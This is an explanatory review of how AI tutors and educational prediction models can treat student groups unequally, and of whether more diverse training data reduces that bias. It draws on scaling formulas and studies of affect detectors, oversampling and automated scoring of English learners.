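# Testing AI Tutors for Bias Before Release, and Whether Diverse Training Data Prevents Unequal Results

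## What AI tutors are and how their responses can be biased

An AI tutor is software that uses artificial intelligence to explain a subject to a student, ask questions, give hints or comment on the student's work. For several decades the main examples were intelligent tutoring systems, programs that keep a record of the skills a student has mastered and use it to choose the next problem or hint. Most new AI tutors use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. One example is Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) lists Khanmigo, Brisk and MagicSchool among the tools that US school districts are piloting for feedback on student writing.

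All these tutors are meant to adapt to the student, which also makes bias possible. A tutor may respond differently to two students because they know different things or because they seem to belong to different groups. A response is biased if its quality or content differs by the student's group when nothing relevant to learning differs.

### From a student's question to the tutor's response

Suppose a ninth-grader has to solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. She writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 as her first step, ends up with x = 7/3, and asks the tutor what went wrong. (She multiplied the 2x by 3 but forgot the 4. The right answer is x = 1.)

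The model behind an AI tutor receives much more text than the student's question, because the tutoring software puts other material in front of it. The developer's instructions come first. In *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLM tutors, these instructions give the student's grade and direct the tutor to guide with questions and hints, without revealing the final answer. Information about the student comes next, which in one version of the test is a single sentence: "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." The conversation so far and the new message follow. Commercial tutors may arrange these parts differently, but the model still produces its response a piece at a time, and every piece can depend on anything in the text it received, including the word "female". The model receives the whole exchange again on the next turn, so a detail from the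 start of the conversation can affect every later response.

A student's identity can reach the model in several ways. The most direct is a field in a student profile. Tan and colleagues point out that companies now have databases linking test scores, attendance and disciplinary records with gender, race and socioeconomic status, and that adaptive products can build learner profiles from them. A name is a weaker sign of identity. In another version of the test by Zhao and colleagues, the tutor received only a name, such as John. The student's own writing can also hint at identity through dialect, typical second-language errors or a mention of home. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs inferred students' identities from their essays.

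Deleting the profile field does not solve the problem, because a model can reconstruct a missing attribute from several features that each correlate with it slightly. Kizilcec and Lee (2020) make this point in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, where they call the approach "fairness through unawareness." They were writing about models that predict grades or dropout from a table of data, and an essay contains far more of these features than a table does.

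However, a model does not necessarily use everything it receives. Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 real tutoring situations and removed one element at a time, such as the hint already given or the student's incorrect steps. They then collected 1,350 responses from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* that the responses changed detectably only when the student's incorrect steps were missing. A profile field may therefore have no effect on the response, and finding out requires changing the field and comparing the responses.

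### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least three findings about a tutor. The first is unequal responses, where two students submit the same work but the tutor treats them differently because of the group each seems to belong to. The second is unequal accuracy, where the tutor misjudges the work or state of mind of one group's students more often than another's. Baker and Hawn (2022), in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, use the word mainly in this sense, for models that perform substantially better or worse across mutually exclusive groups. The third is unequal learning, where one group gains more from the tutor than another.

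Equal responses, equal accuracy and equal learning are different things, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben both make the mistake with the brackets. Ana is still learning English, and Ben grew up speaking it. The tutor correctly marks both steps wrong and gives both students the same hint, which relies on the word "distribute". Ben fixes his equation, but Ana doesn't know the word and gives up. The tutor gave them the same response and was equally accurate for both, but they didn't learn equally. If it had shown Ana the multiplication in numbers, with one short sentence, the responses would have differed but the learning might have been equal. Now suppose Ana solves the next problem and explains it correctly in unusual English, but the tutor treats her explanation as a misconception. The tutor is then inaccurate, and whether Ana learns less as a result depends on what she does with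 the correction.

Accuracy itself has competing definitions. Many tutors contain a detector, a model that infers a student's state, such as boredom or confusion, from logged actions. Let Y = 1 when a student really is confused, D = 1 when the detector flags her as confused, and G be her group. Kizilcec and Lee, whose own example is dropout prediction, describe a criterion called separation, which requires the same error rates in both groups:

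Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b), and likewise for Y = 0.

Another criterion, sufficiency, requires that a flag carry the same meaning in both groups:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).

A detector of confused students can satisfy separation, meaning that its error rates are the same in both groups, while its flags are correct more often in one group than in the other. Suppose it catches 60% of confused students and wrongly flags 20% of the rest in both groups, but 25% of group A and 50% of group B are confused. For every 100 students in each group, it flags 30 in group A, of whom 15 are confused, and 40 in group B, of whom 30 are confused. A flag is therefore correct half the time in group A and three-quarters of the time in group B. Because these measures can disagree, a claim that a tutor is "equally accurate" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

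Unequal learning raises a different problem because groups rarely start at the same level. Kizilcec and Lee describe how a tutor that helps everyone on average can narrow an existing gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. By their definitions, equal gains for both groups satisfy equality, but equity requires larger gains for the group that started behind. Most of the educational technology studies they reviewed found widening gaps, though some found constant or narrowing ones. Which result counts as fair is partly a question of values that inspecting a tutor's responses cannot answer.

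Unequal responses are probably the easiest of these to test for, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because treating students differently is a large part of teaching. If a student has a documented reading disability, a tutor that explains things to her in shorter paragraphs but holds her argument to the same standard as everyone else's is giving ordinary good support. If the label also leads the tutor to soften its comments on her argument, the tutor is relying on an assumption about a group instead of evidence about her. Students learn best at a particular level of difficulty, as *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) points out, so material that is too hard or too easy for them can set them back. Testers can check whether each change meets a need that the particular student has shown or documented. This is harder to judge when a label is relevant to some changes but not others. Knowing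 that a student is an "English language learner", for example, helps a tutor decide how to phrase a hint but is almost no evidence of whether the student can do algebra.

### How developers build a language model, and where bias can arise

Developers train an LLM in stages. In pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller collection suited to a purpose, such as transcripts of good tutoring. They also have people compare alternative responses to the same message, then train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A company building a tutor usually takes a model already trained in these ways and adds its own instructions, examples or teaching materials.

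Lee and colleagues (2024) traced how bias can arise along this path, and Hooshyar and colleagues summarise and extend their account. Web text over-represents some groups and contains stereotypes, and the people who clean it use their own judgement to decide what to remove. Pretraining can then strengthen stereotypes, because they are regularities in the text that help the model make predictions. Kizilcec and Lee give a well-known example from an earlier kind of language model, which learned from Google News articles that "male" is to "computer programmer" as "female" is to "homemaker". Tuning on human ratings adds the raters' preferences. If raters tend to prefer gentle comments on essays by minority students, the model will learn to produce them. Evaluation can fail to reveal these biases when the test cases leave out certain students or when developers report results selectively.

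Adapting a finished model to education leaves some biases from the earlier stages in place and can add new ones, for instance if the tutoring transcripts all come from one kind of school. Lee and colleagues list the stages where bias can enter, but they do not estimate how much each stage contributes to the behaviour of any actual tutor. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot find this out because they cannot inspect the training data.

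Two types of bias matter most for whether more diverse data would help. Both come from a classification that Baker and Hawn take from Suresh and Guttag. Representation bias occurs when the training data contain too few examples from a group, so the model performs worse for that group. Baker and Hawn mention a model for predicting college graduation that worked poorly for Indigenous students, who made up a very small part of the sample. More examples should reduce this kind of error, and researchers can try to express the size of the reduction in a scaling formula. Historical bias occurs when the data accurately record an unfair world. If teachers in the training data marked one group down, adding ten thousand more classrooms where teachers did the same would only reinforce the pattern.

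### The pattern in human feedback

The text from which models learn includes teachers' comments. Psychologists have repeatedly found that feedback given directly to students is less harsh for minority students than for others.

In 2012 Kent Harber, a psychologist at Rutgers University–Newark, and colleagues gave a badly written essay to 113 White middle and high school teachers, according to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*. The researchers had written the essay themselves, but the teachers believed it was by a student who would receive their comments. Some teachers thought the student was Black, some Latino and some White. They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Latino than when they thought the student was White, whether or not they had support from colleagues and administrators. Only teachers who lacked that support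 did the same when they thought the student was Black.

A single score that combines praise and criticism cannot show whether teachers add praise or withhold criticism. *The Feedback Withholding Bias* (Croft, 2011) measured the two separately by having participants highlight good and bad writing in essays. The minority author was presented as Aboriginal in one study and Black in the other. Participants praised White and minority authors equally, but they criticized the Black author less overall. In both studies, the participants who withheld the most criticism were those who wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced but had little personal motivation to avoid prejudice. Withholding criticism hurts students because they cannot correct mistakes they don't know about.

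The direction of the bias seems to depend on who will read the evaluation. Croft notes that in studies that found overly negative judgements, the researchers told evaluators that no one else would see them, while excess praise appeared when evaluators expected the student to read their comments. The excess praise was about the content of the writing and did not extend to mechanical corrections. The same model can serve as a grader and as a tutor, so testing it in one role may not predict its bias in the other.

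Harber's 2023 review, *The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback*, describes the positive bias as "reliable and enduring" in North America and Europe and attributes it mainly to racial anxiety, the worry of many White people that they will reveal prejudice to others or to themselves. An LLM has no such worry, but it could still reproduce the comments that anxious teachers wrote. Tan and colleagues report a similar pattern in feedback from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. This does not establish that the models learned the pattern from teachers, because tuning on the ratings of people who like encouraging responses might have much the same effect.

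### From predictive systems to Khanmigo

Concern about fairness in educational technology is much older than LLMs. Baker and Hawn trace work on bias in educational testing back to the 1960s. Their review deals mostly with predictive systems, which forecast dropout, score essays or estimate what a student knows. The subject drew wide public attention in 2020, when the UK exams regulator used formulas to assign grades and the results favoured students at small independent schools over those at state-funded ones. The older literature concentrates on accuracy partly because researchers could usually check a predictive system against a later fact, such as whether the student dropped out.

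When a tutor writes open-ended text, there is no such fact to check its responses against. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, and by October 2024 its pilot had reached more than 65,000 students, according to Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024). With these systems, researchers began to ask how the models portray learners.

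The largest early attempt was *Laissez-Faire Harms*, for which Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts between August and November 2023 from five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts never mentioned race or gender. A typical one asked for a story of at most 100 words about an American star student who mentors a struggling student. The models supplied the names, and the researchers estimated the race each name suggests partly from Florida voter records, in which some 27 million people report their own race.

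Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, analysed the 150,000 stories set in classrooms. "Maria" appeared in 13,346 stories and needed academic help in about 93% of them. The most frequent name was "Sarah", which suggests a White girl or woman. She was the high performer helping others in about half of her 26,682 stories and took the subordinate role in less than a quarter. Only 47 stories discussed Native Americans, and over three-quarters of those presented them as a historical subject that someone else was studying.

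The contrast between Maria and Sarah is too large to be due to chance. Half the prompts called for a struggling student, which inflates the number of such students but cannot explain why they were so often named Maria. The percentages describe five models as they were in 2023, and developers have since replaced all of them. Vassel and colleagues documented an association between a name and low achievement in stories the models wrote, but they did not test how the models tutor students. To learn whether a tutor built on such a model would give a student named Maria easier problems or gentler criticism, researchers have to give it the same work under different names or descriptions and compare the responses.

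## Theory: when more diverse training data should reduce bias

The argument for diverse training data is that it should reduce representation bias, the extra error a model makes on groups that are rare in its training data. Researchers have expressed this error as a formula, which shows roughly how much extra data should help and makes it easier to see which kinds of bias will remain.

### A formula for a group's error

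Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled how the make-up of a training set affects a model's error on each group of people. In a tutor, the model might be a detector that predicts whether a student is confused, and its error might be the fraction of students it gets wrong. For a group g, they propose:

error ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ², and p determines how fast it shrinks. The second term is error that examples from any student can reduce, with τ² and q playing the same roles as σ² and p. The last term, δ, is error that no amount of data removes.

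Suppose long pauses are a sign of confusion in every group, but students who read in their second language also pause longer when they understand. The detector can learn the link between pausing and confusion from all students' data, which the second term describes. It can learn how long second-language readers normally pause only from their own data, which the first term describes. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data don't help and τ is zero. If group makes no difference to the prediction, σ is zero and the mix of students doesn't matter.

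In an invented example, groups A and B share a training set of 10,000 examples, with σ² = τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0. When B supplies 5% of the examples, its error is 500^(−0.5) + 10,000^(−0.5), or about 0.055. The table gives the results for three mixes, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| B's share of the data | A's error | B's error | Gap | Gap if B's δ is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
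| 5% | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| 20% | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.050 |

Raising B's share from 5% to 20% cuts the gap by about two-thirds and barely worsens results for group A, because A still has 8,000 examples. If the detector receives only clicks and pauses, it cannot tell a confused student from one who is looking up an English word, so δ will be higher for B if students in B look up more words. In that case, shown in the last column, the same change in the mix removes only about a quarter of the gap, and a gap of 0.05 remains even with equal numbers from each group.

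### The best mix for everyone

A developer who cares only about average accuracy might be expected to sample each group in proportion to its share of students. Under the formula, this is usually a mistake. Let γ_g be the group's share of the population. Rolf and colleagues show that the share of the training data that minimises average error is proportional to

(γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

The reason is diminishing returns. One more example from a large group, whose error curve is already flat, improves the model less than one more example from a small group. If σ² is the same for every group, any group of average size or smaller should supply at least its population share of the data. In the invented example, if B makes up 5% of students, it should ideally supply about 12% of the data. Even if B supplies 20%, the average error over all students is slightly lower than if it supplies 5% (0.0217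 against 0.0220). Up to a point, over-representing a minority lowers the average error for the whole population.

The formula for the best mix does not contain δ, so it assigns no extra examples to a group whose high error comes from poor measurement. This is right, because extra examples would not help.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the error formula to five datasets, including one from online courses that Harvard and MIT ran in 2013. For that dataset, the model predicted which students would earn a certificate, and the researchers grouped students by whether they had more than a secondary education. In both groups, the term for total data started larger than the term for the group's own data but shrank faster. This suggests that pooling all students helps most at first and a group's own examples matter more as the dataset grows.

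The exact numbers are much less reliable than the general shape. In another test, the researchers used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to recommend a mix of two genres for the next 40,000. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also found that such fits changed a great deal with small changes in the data. A developer could reasonably use the formula to decide that a small group needs more examples, but not to set a quota.

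### What extra examples cannot fix

How much of a gap more data will remove depends on where the gap comes from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split it into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of students. Variance is how much the resulting models disagree with their own typical prediction. Bias is how far that typical prediction is from the best one that anybody could make from the recorded information. Noise is the error that even the best prediction would contain. The gap between groups a and b is then

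|(noise_a − noise_b) + (bias_a − bias_b) + (variance_a − variance_b)|.

More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new kinds of information about each student reduce noise. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, δ contains the noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data. The differences in variance, bias and noise can cancel one another, so removing one can make the total gap larger.

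In this account, "bias" is a statistical term and does not mean a biased response. Confusingly, however, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often call unequal noise "label bias", where "bias" does refer to discrimination.

Chen and colleagues tried their method on US census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed high earners more often among women than among men. This difference fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The difference was especially large among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suspected that the job categories were too coarse and suggested dividing them further.

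In another experiment, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the sample, while White patients made up 71%. A small group does not always get the worst predictions, so a developer should measure each group's error before deciding whose data to collect.

### Reweighting old data or collecting new data

Collecting data is slow, so developers often reweight what they have. If B makes up 20% of students but only 5% of 10,000 examples, they can count each of B's 500 examples four times and each of A's 9,500 about 0.84 times. This makes the training objective match the real population. However, B still has only 500 examples, and anything unusual about those students is also counted four times. Rolf and colleagues prove that, unless the weights already suit how much the error varies within each group, some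 other mix of data would estimate the same objective with less random variation.

Their experiments mostly support this. Reweighting had little effect on the online-course and census data, and it increased the error on book reviews. A different method, which trains the model to lower the error of whichever group is doing worst, worked better on two image tasks. Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training data, and their advantage shrank once the mix of groups was good. They are worth trying when a developer can't get more data, but they seem to only partly replace it.

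New data usually come from a different source than the existing data, but the formula assumes that extra examples from a group resemble the people the model will serve, and that a larger total never hurts. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in their own skin-cancer data, where leaving out one study with 7,401 of the 16,965 training images improved predictions for patients from the other studies. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe a trade-off in which a larger sample improves a model, but a shift in the kind of people or records it contains can make the model worse. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding an outside dataset lowered accuracy for the worst-off group in 43% of tasks, and in 51% when the researchers kept the total size constant.

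In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested how adding training data affects accuracy for different groups of patients across 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2% on average and the worst lowered it by 4.1%. Increasing a group's share of the data did not reliably improve its accuracy. A better predictor was whether the new data brought the model's average prediction for the group closer to the group's true average. Schools also differ in their curricula and in how students use software, so a tutoring company that adds data from an unfamiliar district could likewise lower accuracy for some groups.

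### Which differences between groups matter

Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation for why a group's share of the training data sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. If examples from two groups with the same correct answer produce similar numbers, the network can learn about one group from the other, but if the numbers are far apart, it needs examples from both. They fine-tuned models on 11 versions of each dataset, with a group's share running from 0% to 100%, and found that the distance between the groups' numbers predicted how much the share mattered. In two large models for reading chest X-rays, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by the type of image raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

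By the same reasoning, a tutor's developer should probably focus less on matching census categories and more on differences that change what students write, such as dialect or second-language errors. This is an extrapolation, since three of the four main datasets contained images and the fourth contained online comments labelled for toxicity.

Some direct evidence comes from *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, in which Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models and measured how well each predicted written English from different countries. As they increased computing power, the gap with US English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Countries with more English speakers online did better, as expected if a group's own examples matter. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues) similarly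 found that a model's error on a family of languages depended on that family's share of the training text.

But when Held and colleagues kept the size of the model fixed and only added text, the relative gaps didn't change. The shifts between countries came from larger models. If a developer enlarges a dataset without changing its mix, every group's examples grow in proportion, and under the formula all the errors can then fall by the same percentage (they do so exactly when p = q and δ = 0). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that data may not even be the main cause of such disparities. Tutoring a Nigerian student well also requires more than predicting Nigerian English well.

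### Too little data and biased data

Everything so far concerns prediction error caused by too few examples, but much of the bias people worry about in AI tutors is of a different kind.

Biased labels are a form of historical bias. More data of the same kind reinforces this bias, and the labels also mislead the developer. Suppose teachers tend to label correct explanations in a certain dialect as confused. As a detector learns this pattern from more examples, its measured error will fall, because developers measure error against the same teachers' labels. The developer sees the error gap between speakers of that dialect and other students close, while the tutor treats those speakers worse. Chen and colleagues put historical bias in labels outside the scope of their work, and Rolf and colleagues warn that a data mix chosen for accuracy on systematically wrong labels would not serve the real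 goal.

Stereotypes in an LLM are a similar case. The models that so often made "Maria" the struggling student may have had plenty of training text about girls with Hispanic names. If that text often associated these girls with struggling in school, more text like it would only make a model's estimate of the association more precise. Developers could instead choose text that portrays these students differently, but that would change the content of the examples as well as their number, and the formula has no term for content.

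The argument also doesn't cover a tutor that changes its teaching when told a student's race. Open-ended comments have no correct answer, so comparing error rates across groups cannot reveal differences in them.

More data could even make this behaviour more likely. Suppose again that 25% of students in group A and 50% in group B are confused, and that a detector receives each student's group along with some ambiguous work. The most accurate detector will give a student from B a higher probability of confusion than a student from A with identical work. With more examples from B, the detector will estimate this difference more accurately and rely on it more. This may be acceptable for forecasting how many students need help. But a student in B who understands the lesson gets unnecessary hints because other students in the group are confused, which is a biased response under the definition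 used for tutors.

So a developer needs to know what is causing the bias before buying data. If a detector fails mostly on students who are rare in the training set, and its errors fall as their number rises, collecting more data from those students makes sense. If the tutor gives different students different comments on the same essay, the theory gives no reason to expect more essays to help.

### The costs of collecting more

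Even where more data would reduce bias, people have to provide it. To count the students from each group in a dataset, a developer must record or infer each student's race, disability or home language, which schools and families may have good reasons to withhold. Rolf and colleagues caution that targeted data collection can burden people with surveillance or bypass their consent.

Students in a smaller group may each have to supply more data. Suppose B makes up 5% of the 20,000 students in a school system and a developer wants 2,000 examples from B and 8,000 from A. The 1,000 students in B would have to supply two records each, while fewer than half of the students in A would need to supply one. Two records from the same student also overlap, so they add less information than the formula implies.

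Developers may not know whom to ask, either. *Designing Data* (Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 people at a large technology company who had experience of machine learning and data collection. Many said they could not tell in advance which differences between people would matter, and early projects tended to use whoever was easy to recruit. One pointed out that people who had problems with a system were invisible to it because they didn't like using it. Students who give up on a tutor will likewise leave few records for improving it.

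The returns also diminish. In the invented example, the first 1,500 extra records from B lower its error by 0.022, but the next 6,000 lower it by only 0.011. A developer would have to justify asking a small group of students for those 6,000 records.

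## Experiments on which students a model is trained on

Whether a developer should ask a small group of students for more records depends partly on how badly a model works without those records. Researchers can measure this by training the same kind of model on different sets of students and testing each version on each group. They have done this with detectors and with programs that score written answers, because they can check both against human judgement.

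### Detectors that failed at other schools

A tutor can use a detector to decide when to step in. D'Mello and Jensen's *Emotional Learning Analytics* describes a tutor that responds to signs of mild boredom with an encouraging remark. If the detector works for only some students, the others will get these remarks at the wrong moments.

*Population validity for educational data mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2014) studied detectors of students' emotions and engagement in ASSISTments, a platform that gives middle school students maths problems, hints and immediate feedback. Observers watched one student at a time for up to 20 seconds and noted whether the student seemed bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed in the work. The researchers trained the detectors to reproduce these notes from the log of the student's actions. The students lived in the northeastern United States.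 Those in urban schools were mostly Latino and from lower-income families, those in rural schools mostly White and lower-income, and those in suburban schools mostly White or East Asian and higher-income.

The researchers used two measures of accuracy. Kappa is the agreement between detector and observer beyond what luck would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of observations on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if the observer marks 30 of 100 observations as bored and the detector also flags 30, but only 15 of the flags match, they agree on those 15 and on the 55 that neither marked. Then p_o is 0.70, p_e is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. The other measure, A′, does not depend on the cutoff score for flagging a student as bored. It is the probability that the detector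 gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when a student was bored than to one when a student was not. A detector that guesses has a kappa of 0 and an A′ of 0.5.

*Ensuring Reliability of Educational Data Mining Detectors for Diverse Populations of Learners*, an earlier account of the project by Baker, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, reported averages across the detectors. Detectors trained on one population had a kappa of 0.27 and an A′ of 0.66 on new students from that population, but a kappa of 0.003 and an A′ of 0.51, close to chance, on students from the other populations. Training on all three populations together recovered almost all of the lost performance, with a kappa of 0.24 and an A′ of 0.66.

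These pooled averages hid a weaker result for rural students. In the 2014 article, Ocumpaugh and colleagues reported that models generalised less well to them than to urban and suburban students, and that pooling did not fully solve the problem. The quality of the rural records may be part of the cause. In *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021) reused the urban and suburban data but left out the rural schools because of data-quality problems. If poor records caused the errors, those errors belong to the part of the scaling formula that adding more examples does not reduce.

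The reused data also help explain why the detectors failed outside their own population. Observers judged suburban students to be concentrating in 94% of observations, against 56% for urban students. A detector trained on suburban students learns to predict concentration nearly all the time, which could push its kappa towards zero for urban students even if it still ranked them correctly. But the average A′ also fell to about 0.5, so the detectors mostly could not rank the students either, and moving the cut-off would not have fixed them.

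It is less clear that the difference between urban and suburban life was responsible. All 222 urban students in these data attended one school, so "new students from the same population" meant other students at that school. A detector could do well there by learning how the school used the software, and fail at any other school, urban or not. A developer should therefore test a detector at schools that supplied no training data.

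Collecting local data may not take much classroom time. Karumbaiah and colleagues describe earlier work in which an algorithm chose which student to observe next. Detectors trained this way reached useful accuracy with as few as 70 observations, or about 20 minutes in a classroom. In their own experiments, Karumbaiah and colleagues started the process with older data from another kind of school, and in some cases the mismatch made training worse.

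### A larger study with the opposite result

*Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset* (Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello, 2019) used data from 69,174 students who worked on an online maths platform over a school year. The researchers grouped the students by demographics and by how they typically used the platform. An affect detector trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and separate detectors for each group were only slightly better than one detector for everybody.

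Sample size is the most obvious difference from the ASSISTments study. When Jensen and colleagues simulated smaller samples, training sets below 1,500 produced unstable models. The urban school in ASSISTments had supplied only 755 observations and the suburban schools 1,772. However, an unstable model should do badly on everyone, and the ASSISTments detectors were clearly better than chance on new students from their own population. The small samples probably made the detectors more likely to learn habits peculiar to one school. The ASSISTments data that Karumbaiah and colleagues reused describe each observation with 92 features, which gave the detectors many chances to do this. The larger study used 22 general features, such as pausing a video or taking a quiz, so its detectors had fewer chances.

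The labels also differed: D'Mello and Jensen explain that the larger study collected 133,966 reports from the students themselves, covering 18 states from boredom to curiosity. An outside observer has to infer boredom from posture, expression and talk. If students in different towns show boredom differently, or observers read them differently, the relationship between clicks and labels will vary by town even when the relationship between clicks and boredom does not. Self-reports remove the observer, but they depend on how students interpret words like "confused". *Says Who?* compared detectors trained on the two kinds of label and found that those trained on self-reports captured students' underlying motivation, while those trained on observations seemed to capture more of what was happening in the moment.

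How researchers group students may matter most. If they sort students partly by how they use a platform, classmates can fall into different clusters. A detector that transfers from one cluster to another may therefore never have been tested at an unfamiliar school, which is where the ASSISTments detectors failed.

The larger study's detectors were also less accurate, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The correlation between predicted and reported states averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. Detectors this weak can be of little use even if they are equally accurate for all groups.

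The studies differ in all these respects at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Developers usually have to choose between one pooled model and several separate ones. In both studies, though, a model trained on all students did nearly as well for a group as a model trained on that group.

A developer can also compromise by training a shared model and then adjusting a copy for each group. Chu, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Biases in Student Performance Prediction via Attention-Based Personalized Federated Learning*, tried this on three online engineering courses and reported that predictions of who would pass improved for every group. They also changed how the model learned from students' activity, so the adjusted copies may account for only part of the improvement. The method requires knowing each student's group, and in one of the courses 49%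 of students had not given their gender.

Including a group in the pooled data does not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) trained affect detectors for MATHia, a commercial maths tutor, on data from a mixed group of students in one small city. For confusion, the equivalent of A′ was 0.72 for boys, 0.62 for girls and 0.55 for students from one West African country. The analysis covered 95 students, and the researchers treat such differences as reasons to check a larger sample. They did not vary the training mix, so the differences could be due to too few examples or to something else.

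### Copying records from rare groups

A developer who cannot collect more data can copy the records of under-represented students. This method, called oversampling, has much the same effect as reweighting. Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tested it on models that predict which students will do badly and need help. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of struggling students that the model missed.

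One dataset came from TugLet, a game in which middle school students work out the strength of tug-of-war teams. Although boys and girls were almost equally represented, as were the two schools, the model failed to identify 70% of struggling boys and 53% of struggling girls.

The other dataset covered 191 students in a university linear algebra course, 35% of them women. Cock and colleagues copied records according to gender, to gender combined with the country of the student's school diploma, or to learning behaviour. They used five profiles of learning behaviour, such as students who worked regularly and students who managed their time badly.

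| Basis for copying records | Gap between women and men | Gap between countries |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gender and country | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Learning behaviour | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Correcting for gender alone considerably widened the gap between countries. A developer who checked only gender would have counted this as a success. Copying by behaviour reduced both gaps without using demographic information, which is useful where schools cannot share that information, but it widened the difference in false alarms between women and men.

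These numbers are probably too favourable. The researchers tried several ways of copying the records for each row and kept the one with the smallest average gap, so some of the improvement may be luck. Small samples make this more likely. About 80 students failed the course, and roughly 28 of them were women if women failed as often as men. That is about three women in each of the ten rounds of testing, so missing one more of them changes the rate for that round by a third. The finding that copying by one attribute can harm students grouped by another seems more useful than the exact gaps.

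### Scoring the work of English learners

Automated scoring is closer to what an LLM tutor does, since both have to judge whether a student's written answer is right. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the mix of students in the training data. The researchers used 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each scored 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four sets of responses that were the same size and differed only in that mix. They tested every version on a natural mix of students, about 15% of whom were English learners.

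For questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 responses from English learners, the mix made no statistically significant difference, but it mattered for the ten questions with only about 200. The table gives the median results for those ten. The score gap is how much higher other students scored than English learners on average.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.49 |
| BERT, natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
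| BERT, equal numbers | 76% | 0.37 |
| BERT, no English learners | 74% | 0.43 |
| BERT, only English learners | 54% | 0.14 |

The last model had the smallest score gap but was also the least accurate. For at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as happens when a model gives every response the same score. English learners had lower scores on average, so a small training set of only their responses may contain too few good answers for a model to learn to recognize them.

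Guo and colleagues conclude that enough data removes the bias, but their evidence has three weaknesses. First, they measured accuracy over all students together, so a drop of 20 percentage points for English learners alone would lower overall accuracy by only 3 points. Second, the statistical test for score gaps had little power. The middle band contained only five questions, and with five pairs of numbers this test cannot give a p-value below 0.06, however large the differences are. Third, they treated the human scores as correct, so a model that reproduced the scorers' bias against English learners would pass.

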